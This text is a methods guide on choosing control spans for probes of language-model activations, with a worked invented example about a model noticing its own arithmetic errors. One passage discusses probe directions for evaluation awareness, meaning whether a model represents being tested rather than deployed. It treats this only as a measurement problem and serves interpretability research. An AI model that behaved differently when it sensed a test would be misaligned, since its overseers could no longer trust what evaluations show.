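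In the last row, the question without the word "Answer" hardly changed the direction. Poulis and colleagues also tried a meaningless opening, "Green table running bright.", followed by the statement and "Answer:". The direction again differed from the plain prompt's in most layers, though less than with the real question. Much of the shift therefore seems to depend on reading after a cue to answer instead of at the end of a statement.

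Two full stops can be the same token but have different roles in the text. The full stop after "Answer" marks where the model is about to respond, while the one after "France" ends a sentence. A control should match the target on both the token and its role.

### When the thing under test chooses the token

With maximum pooling, the position read in each span depends on the probe, which can cause problems even when the spans are equal in length. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, measured the effect of a similar choice in the evaluation of sparse autoencoders. Researchers usually test how much a feature matters by switching it off at the token where it is strongest and measuring how much the model's predictions change. Nearly the same feature in another autoencoder may be strongest at a different token, so a comparison of the two would measure them in different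 places.

Noël trained six autoencoders from the same starting weights, so each feature began as the same direction in all six. The runs differed by one training choice at a time, such as the learning rate or the order of the text. On Gemma-2-2B, two autoencoders picked the same token for a feature only 13.9% of the time, compared with 3.5% by chance. Noël then measured all six at the same tokens.

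1. For each feature, list the tokens where it is active in all six autoencoders.
2. At each token, record the lowest of the six strengths.
3. Choose the tokens where this lowest strength is greatest.

With two autoencoders, a token with strengths 3 and 3 would be selected over one with strengths 5 and 1, because no single autoencoder determines the position.

On the same set of features, the share of variance that looked like disagreement between autoencoders about particular features fell from 7.6% to 0.0% (indistinguishable from zero) on Gemma-2-2B, and from 11.9% to 2.4% on Gemma-3-1B. The size of the drop depends partly on the rule for choosing shared tokens, since a different rule gave 6.3% on Gemma-3-1B. The analysis covers only features that were active at a common token in all six, which were 55% of the features on one model and 35% on the other.

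As the evaluation text grew sixteenfold, agreement on the token in Gemma-2-2B fell from 18.1% to 10.0%, because each autoencoder's maximum could fall on more tokens. Longer spans would likewise add candidate tokens for a maximum-pooled probe. Its score might come from "probably" in a hedged sentence and from a comma in the control, but the researcher would see only the two scores. Recording which token produced each maximum would at least reveal the mismatch.

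### The prompt behind a direction

Even when the target and control are read at the same token, the text before it can change the probe's direction. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) tested this for evaluation awareness. Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary deployment, placed each before identical tasks, and calculated a difference-in-means direction for each of the 36 test-deployment pairs.

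| Directions compared | Cosine, mean pooling | Cosine, last token |
|---|---|---|
| Same descriptions, different tasks | 0.9995 | 0.9835 |
| Different descriptions | 0.3749 | 0.3520 |

Changing the tasks hardly changed the direction, but changing the descriptions rotated it by about 68 degrees. Mean pooling might have exaggerated the rotation, because the average includes the words of the descriptions. That is unlikely to be the main reason for it, since the directions differed just as much at the last token.

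The choice of descriptions also affected a conclusion about model size. The correlation between size and the direction's score across four Qwen2.5 models ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 over the 36 pairs of descriptions, and was positive for 21 of them. Correlations over four models are very unstable, but each pair's trend was fairly consistent when Noël recalculated it on separate halves of the test items. Two earlier studies had reported opposite trends, both within this range.

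Noël tried 12 versions of the procedure that all fitted the published description but differed in details such as which layers they included, whether they dropped whitespace tokens before averaging, and how the file encoded newlines. These differences accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the score, more than any other single factor in that analysis.

A researcher can't remove this dependence by finding a neutral prompt, because any wording is one choice among many. In practice, the researcher can give targets and controls the same surrounding prompt, repeat the study with several prompts, and report every result.

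### Fixing the position in advance

If a researcher tries five reading positions and each test independently has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The true figure is probably lower because activations at nearby tokens are related, but picking the best position after seeing the results still makes the result look stronger than it is. A written rule that fixes the position beforehand avoids this.

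1. Start from the claim. In a left-to-right model, the reading position must come at or after the last word needed to recognise the property.
2. Choose a token that occurs in both the target and the control, with the same role in each. If no such token exists, plan a swap like the one from colon to full stop.
3. When pooling, use the same number of tokens from every span.
4. List the tokens to exclude, such as whitespace and the special token at the start of the text. In one autoencoder that Noël tested, including that first token changed the share of variance explained from 0.863 to −3.5, so a single token can ruin an average.
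5. Train and test the probe at the same position, which Sadeghi and Becker's test of maximum pooling did not do.
6. Print the tokens that the script actually reads in a few dozen pairs, without looking at any scores.
7. Name one main position and one alternative, and report both results.

When theory gives no reason to prefer one position, the researcher can choose one using exploratory data and keep it fixed for the final test. For example, the forum report selected the last four tokens on one Llama model before testing them on another.

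For "The bridge is probably safe." and "The bridge is certainly safe.", the rule leaves two good candidates, "safe" and the full stop. Both come after the hedge, and each is the same token with the same role in both sentences. If the claim is about the whole sentence, the full stop is the natural main position, with "safe" as the alternative. Reading at "probably" and "certainly" would break the rule because the tokens differ.

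## Using both controls together: a worked example and how to read the results

Separators and content matches fail in different ways, so researchers can use each to check the other. The example in this section is invented, so we know the correct answer in advance and can see how far each control's result is from it.

### An invented study of noticed errors

A researcher wants to know whether a model represents noticing its own error. The model solves word problems in writing, and one solution contains "There are 12 crates of 15 jars, so she has 170 jars. Wait, 12 × 15 is 180." The second sentence is the target span. The researcher reads the model's activations at the full stop of that sentence, which is token 800 of the solution.

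Suppose the probe's score is a sum of five parts:

- 0.4 if the model has noticed an error;
- 0.8 if the token is a boundary token, such as a full stop;
- 0.6 if the passage has the target's topical content, the jar calculation;
- 0.5 if the text type is a written maths solution;
- 0.002 for every token of position.

The target scores 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 1.6 = 3.9. Only the 0.4 supports the claim, but a real researcher would see just the total. The researcher tries five controls.

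1. **Earlier separator:** the full stop after "She drives to the market on Friday.", 300 tokens earlier in the same solution.
2. **Position-matched separator:** a full stop at token 800 of a solution to an unrelated problem.
3. **Content match ending mid-sentence:** a copy of the solution that has the correct 180 in the first sentence and continues "Wait, 12 × 15 is 180 and". The researcher reads "and", at token 800.
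4. **Content match in another text type:** an email that contains the same correct calculation, with its full stop at token 800.
5. **Full match:** a copy of the solution that reads "so she has 180 jars. Wait, 12 × 15 is 180."

| Control | Control's score | What only the target has | Target's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier separator | 2.3 | Property 0.4, content 0.6, position 0.6 | 1.6 |
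| Position-matched separator | 2.9 | Property 0.4, content 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Content match ending mid-sentence | 2.7 | Property 0.4, boundary 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Content match in another text type | 3.0 | Property 0.4, text type 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Full match | 3.5 | Property 0.4 | 0.4 |

Comparing against the earlier separator makes the effect look four times its real size. Adding more earlier separators wouldn't help, because they would only make the estimate of 1.6 more precise. If the probe contained no information about noticed errors, the five advantages would be 1.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, so comparisons with the first four controls would still suggest that it did.

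In this example, the content match that ends mid-sentence does worse than the position-matched separator, but neither type of control is always stricter. If a boundary token added only 0.1, the same content match would give 0.5 and be the better control.

The separators remain useful once the researcher has a full match. A 300-token difference in position accounts for the drop from 1.6 to 1.0, and content accounts for the equal drop from 1.0 to 0.4. Anyone who wants to use the probe as a detector needs to know this, because the probe would give high scores to jar calculations late in a solution whether or not they contain an error.

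### When the property acts only at boundary tokens

These calculations assume that every part adds the same amount everywhere. Suppose instead that noticing an error adds 0.4 at a boundary token and nothing in the middle of a sentence. The five advantages stay the same because the researcher reads the target at a full stop. The table therefore doesn't show that the assumption is wrong.

The table leaves out content, text type and position, which are the same in every cell. The problem appears when the researcher has no full match and tries to calculate the advantage it would give. The content match that ends mid-sentence gives an advantage of 1.2, which includes the effect of the boundary token. The obvious correction is to measure that effect separately and subtract it.

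| | Error noticed | No error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Mid-sentence | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Boundary effect | 1.2 | 0.8 | |

The measured boundary effect is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 in error-free text and 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 in the target sentences. Under the original assumption, the boundary effect would be 0.8 in both columns and the two answers would agree. The researcher has to compare matched targets and controls at each position and report the two results separately.

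Real properties can behave this way. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) tested instructions to think about a concept during a sentence and found the concept most strongly at punctuation and determiners such as "the", the tokens with the least content of their own.

A summary of a well-designed experiment can also hide an interaction. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step of a model's written reasoning, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They first altered only numbers in the easy GSM8K problems and only text in harder tasks, so difficulty and type of edit changed together. They then ran the missing combinations. In GSM8K, Gemma-2-9B reached a wrong answer 3.9% of the time after a number was altered and 6.5% of the time after text was altered. In harder multistep arithmetic, the rates were 64.5% for numbers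 and at most 24.2% for text.

Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of edit. But the type of edit made a difference of about 3 points in one task and at least 40 in the other, so the 0.8% describes neither task well.

### Four possible results

A probe passes a control if the targets score clearly higher than the control spans. With one set of position-matched separators and one set of content matches, a probe can pass both controls, only the separator control, only the content control, or neither.

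| Separators | Content matches | Most likely reading | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The signal is local and doesn't come from the matched content. The property is a candidate. | New wording and a second text type |
| Pass | Fail | The probe detects topic or wording. | Whether the controls have the property too, or the matching removed it |
| Fail | Pass | The signal extends over the whole document, or the probe detects traces of editing. | Separators before and after the target; edited targets |
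| Fail | Fail | There is no evidence for the property at this layer and reading position. | Sample size, and a property the probe should find |

The third result doesn't rule out the property, because the property may be a lasting state. For example, a model that notices an error might stay cautious until the end of the solution.

A comparison with a control can also be inconclusive. An advantage of 0.4 with an interval from −0.3 to 1.1 is compatible with no effect and with a large one, so calling it a failure would overstate what the study found. A significant advantage over separators and a nonsignificant advantage over content matches don't show that the two advantages differ. To test that, the researcher has to calculate the difference between them and an interval for that difference.

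### Overmatching on "wait"

Overmatching means matching controls on something that is part of the property being studied or a consequence of it. If a model always begins with "wait" when it notices an error, and never writes the word otherwise, then every span containing "wait" has the property and none can serve as a control. With controls that lack the word, the probe can succeed just by recognising "wait".

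A definition alone can create this problem. Jiang and colleagues counted a solution as backtracking if it contained any of 13 phrases, such as "Wait", "Hmm" or "I made a mistake", and 1,584 of 4,550 solutions did. This is a convenient way to sort solutions, but any control containing one of the phrases would count as a target.

The full match in the hypothetical study has a "Wait" that doesn't follow an error. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models write one. Models were given pairs of unfinished solutions, one correct and one with an inserted arithmetic error, and the next two sentences they wrote were checked for "wait". A version of OLMo-3 7B trained by reinforcement learning wrote it after 73.7% of the solutions with an error and 25.4% of those without one.

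Controls therefore exist for this model, but matching on "wait" would discard almost half the targets. With 1,000 solutions of each kind, 737 continuations after an error would contain "wait", compared with 254 of the error-free ones. That allows 254 pairs with the word and 263 without it, which keeps 517 of the 1,000 targets. Matching on the exact spelling would discard more, because the share written "Wait," with a capital and a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5% during training.

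The answer differs for other models. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens while solving 91.4% of the problems on a standard mathematics test. A researcher who searched its output for "wait" to find errors the model had noticed would find almost none, however many it had corrected.

A "wait" without an error often introduces a routine check. *Oops, Wait* (2026) divides occurrences of the word by whether they come before or after a sharp rise in the answer's probability. Before the rise, "wait" usually introduces a reconsideration or extension of the reasoning, and after it the model is usually double-checking a solution it already has. Occurrences after the rise would make good controls for the word, but they come later in the solution, so the researcher would have to match position again.

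#### Defining the property without the word

One way to avoid overmatching is to read the activation before the word appears. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) found features just before "wait" that predict the word and also affect how the model then reasons. In the invented study, the researcher could read the activation at the full stop after "170 jars", which is the same token in the target and the control. A high score there might only mean that the model is about to write "wait", so some controls should be full stops that precede a "wait" after a correct step.

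Researchers can also define the property by what the model does. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason without writing anything, so no word is available to identify backtracking. It counts a case as backtracking if one answer leads for at least three consecutive steps, a different answer later leads for at least three, and the second is the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases for one version of the model. Only 52% of these reversals ended at the correct answer, so a change of answer doesn't necessarily mean the model detected an error.

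Jia and Mu show how much a label based on words can distort a probing result. They wanted to separate continuations in which the model explicitly corrected the altered step from ones in which it ignored the step and still got the right answer. They first labelled a continuation "self-correction" if it contained "wait" or "actually". But some of the text they had inserted already contained such words, and in other cases the model recovered without using any of them. When they had a language model assign new labels, the accuracy of the same kind of probe on the same activations fell from 99.9% to 75.0%, because much of the original score had come from the type of edit.

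The new labels also have problems. The share of correct recoveries labelled as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of the labelling prompt. Two people labelled 500 continuations and agreed on 97.4% of them, but after they had settled their disagreements, the labels used in the study matched theirs on only 76.0%. Most of the mismatches were silent recoveries that the language model had labelled as self-corrections. This distinction matters most for a study of noticed errors, so people should label at least a sample of the targets and controls.

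### Trade-offs between the controls

| Control | Cost | Sample size | Naturalness | Confounds left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-document separator | A short script | Many spans, but no more documents | Original text | Content, wording, position |
| Position-matched separator | A script and a large collection | Limited by shared positions | Original text | Content, wording, differences between documents |
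| Content match found by searching | Many hours of reading | Usually small | Original text | Remaining wording, source |
| Edited full match | Writing and checking each pair | Dozens or hundreds | Text the model might never write | Traces of editing, cues in the edit |

The last cell applies to the invented study too. In the full match, the number 180 appears in both sentences, while the target has 170 and then 180. A probe could separate the target from the full match by detecting the repeated number. The researcher could test this with a third version, "There are 12 crates of 15 jars and 170 lids. Wait, 12 × 15 is 180.", which has two different numbers and no error.

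Natural text tends to be less controlled than constructed text, but a study can use both. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) tested probes for grammatical structure first on ordinary sentences and then on constructed ones. Some constructed sentences put adverbs between the subject and the verb, as in "The cat quickly and silently walks", to change the distance between them. Others nested one clause inside another to change the depth while keeping the subject and verb adjacent. Distance and depth both strongly affected accuracy on the constructed sentences, consistent with the results on ordinary text.

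For most studies, it makes sense to run separators on everything first, then put the remaining effort into a modest number of full matches. A small number of pairs can be enough if the differences are consistent.

### Splitting the data by question

The rule that keeps all spans from one document on the same side of the training and test split also applies to all versions of a question and to both members of a matched pair. Otherwise the probe can recognise a question from training. Jia and Mu had up to 15 altered versions of each question and grouped them by question. Ignoring the groups changed their accuracy by no more than two points, but a researcher can't know the size of the effect before checking.

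Grouping by question may not be enough if different questions share parts. *Learning to Read Out* probed Pythia-6.9B for comparisons between two numbers, such as whether 64 or 84 is greater. It kept each pair of numbers on one side of the split, but the same number could appear in pairs on both sides. The probes were 86% to 89% accurate on the model's initial random weights. They had probably learned a value for each number from its token, and the paper concludes that these results don't show that the model encodes the comparison.

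The invented study has the same weakness if "12 × 15" appears in many problems. The researcher could keep all problems with the same product together and also run the probe on an untrained copy of the model.

### Paired differences and whole documents

Some problems may raise the score of every span in their solutions. Subtracting each control from its own target removes this variation. Suppose three pairs have these scores:

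| Pair | Target | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 0.3 |

Each target scores higher than its own control. But across all nine combinations of target and control, the target scores higher in only six, so the ordinary AUROC is 0.67. The paired differences are better for testing the claim, while the AUROC measures how well the probe would work as a detector on unpaired text.

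To get an interval, the researcher can resample whole documents, as Jung and colleagues did with their stories.

1. For each target, subtract the average score of its controls.
2. Average these differences within each document, and then across documents.
3. Draw as many documents as the study has, at random and with replacement, and repeat step 2.
4. Do this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

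In a paired study, the two versions of a solution count as one document. If one problem has several solutions, the researcher should resample problems. Kou and colleagues did this for their paired solutions, and the need is clear in their data, where a single solution could contain "wait" 36 times.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. With m spans per document and a correlation of r between spans from the same document, the effective number of spans is

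effective number = total / (1 + (m − 1) × r).

For 20 documents with 30 spans each and a within-document correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size is 600 / 6.8, or about 88. Treating the 600 spans as independent would make the confidence interval less than half as wide as it should be.

Resampling blocks of text within a document doesn't solve this. *Learning to Read Out* resampled 256-token blocks to compute one set of intervals on Wikipedia text, and it states that these intervals don't measure variation across documents.

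### Balance and permutation tests

A balance table shows how similar the targets and controls are on each listed difference. Researchers often fill it with p-values, but those depend heavily on sample size. With 20 spans in each group, a gap of half a standard deviation in position isn't significant (p is about 0.12). With 10,000 in each, a gap of 0.04 standard deviations is highly significant and almost certainly harmless. An effect size avoids this:

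standardised difference = (target mean − control mean) / standard deviation.

If the targets start 30 tokens later on average and positions have a standard deviation of 300, the standardised difference is 0.1. Many researchers treat anything below about 0.1 as acceptable, but it is better to estimate how much the gap could change the result. If the score rises by 0.002 per token, a 30-token gap adds 0.06, which is 15% of the 0.4 effect that the invented study is designed to detect.

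Permutation tests have a limit that papers sometimes overlook. The researcher shuffles the labels B times, counts the k shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels, and calculates

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1).

With 20 permutations, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, which is just low enough for a single test at the 5% level. *Learning to Read Out* tests 35 word categories, and a simple correction for 35 tests requires p to be at most 0.05/35, which would take at least 699 permutations per category. The study instead compares each category's score with the 95th percentile of its 20 shuffled scores. This is slightly more lenient than requiring the score to beat all 20, because the percentile falls between the two highest. About two of the 35 categories would pass by chance. All 35 passed, so chance can't plausibly explain the overall result, but the results don't support a strong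 claim about any one category.

The number of pairs also limits how small the p-value can be. Shuffling labels within a pair either swaps target and control or leaves them as they are, so four pairs allow only 16 labelings. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is therefore 1/16, or 0.0625, however large the differences are.

### What a coin flip adds

Matching balances the differences a researcher has listed, and random assignment also balances the unlisted ones, on average. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) combines the two to study how training on a document changes a model. It uses likelihoods instead of activations, but the design applies to control spans as well.

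One study repeated a 50-billion-token training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, and replaced about 0.2% of the data with 7,814 of its own documents. The developer's released model was trained on the same data in the same order, except for those replacements.

1. Group candidate documents by source and length, sort them by how difficult the earlier model found them, and pair neighbours.
2. Flip a coin to decide which document in each pair goes into the training data.
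3. Measure how much more likely each document is under the new model than under the released one.
4. Subtract the held-out document's gain from the inserted document's gain.

Across 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, the inserted documents, each seen once in training, gained an average of 0.0221 nats per token more than their held-out partners (a nat is a unit of log-likelihood). The held-out documents gained an average of 0.0243, although neither model had trained on them. Training on other papers from the same field probably accounts for much of this gain. Without subtracting the held-out documents' gain, the apparent effect would have been roughly twice as large.

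The coin flip also justifies the significance test, because it makes each difference equally likely to be positive or negative if inserting a document has no effect. Banaei and colleagues randomly flipped the signs of the differences 100,000 times, and the average was never as large as the one they observed. A researcher can run this test on any matched pairs, but without random assignment they must assume that nothing else consistently differs between the two members of each pair.

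Their results show how much pairing can help. The inserted document had the larger gain in 85.4% of pairs, while the unpaired AUROC was 0.767. The average difference divided by its standard deviation, which they call d_z, was 0.71. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the number of pairs needed is about

n = 6.18 / d_z²,

which here gives 13. If the invented study's differences average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.8, d_z is 0.5 and the researcher needs 25 pairs from separate problems.

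#### What a coin flip can't fix

In one group of 278 pairs, Banaei and colleagues used a coin flip to choose which paper in each pair to insert into the training data, but they inserted text taken from the paper's LaTeX source and scored the held-out partner as text extracted from a PDF. The released model, which had not trained on the inserted papers, separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.84. When they scored both papers in the same format, the AUROC fell to 0.48 for LaTeX and 0.47 for PDF, and they left the group out of their pooled results.

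A placebo test looks for a difference where the treatment can't have caused one. In a probing study with controls from other documents, the researcher can run the probe on tokens that come before the error. If the probe already separates targets from controls there, the match has failed.

In the invented study, the researcher could flip a coin for each pair to decide the direction of editing. On heads, the researcher starts with a solution that contains an error and corrects it to make the control. On tails, the researcher starts with a correct solution and inserts an error to make the target. Traces of editing then appear in targets and controls about equally often.

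The coin flip determines which solutions contain an error, but not which errors the model notices. Comparing noticed with unnoticed errors therefore brings back the original problem, since the noticed ones may be easier to spot. Inserted errors also aren't the model's own, so a study that relies on them should limit its claim to errors in text the model reads, or repeat the test on errors the model made.

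### What a paper should report

Readers need enough detail to work out which explanations the controls exclude:

- the claim in one sentence, and the rule that decides whether a span has the property;
- how often people agree with the labels, on a sample that includes controls;
- how the researcher found or wrote each type of control, with several complete pairs printed in full;
- the number of targets before and after matching, and why any dropped out;
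- standardised differences for position, length and the other listed features;
- the reading position, the layer and when the researcher chose them;
- the target's advantage over each type of control separately, with intervals;
- the number of documents or questions, and which of these the researcher split and resampled;
- the number of permutations and the smallest p-value they allow;
- every control the researcher tried, including the ones that the probe failed.

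The results of the invented study might read: "We compared 60 pairs from 60 problems, after dropping nine whose labels were unclear. At the final full stop, targets scored 1.0 above position-matched separators (95% interval 0.7 to 1.3) and 0.4 above full matches (0.2 to 0.6). In the middle of the sentence, the difference between targets and full matches was 0.0 (−0.2 to 0.2)."
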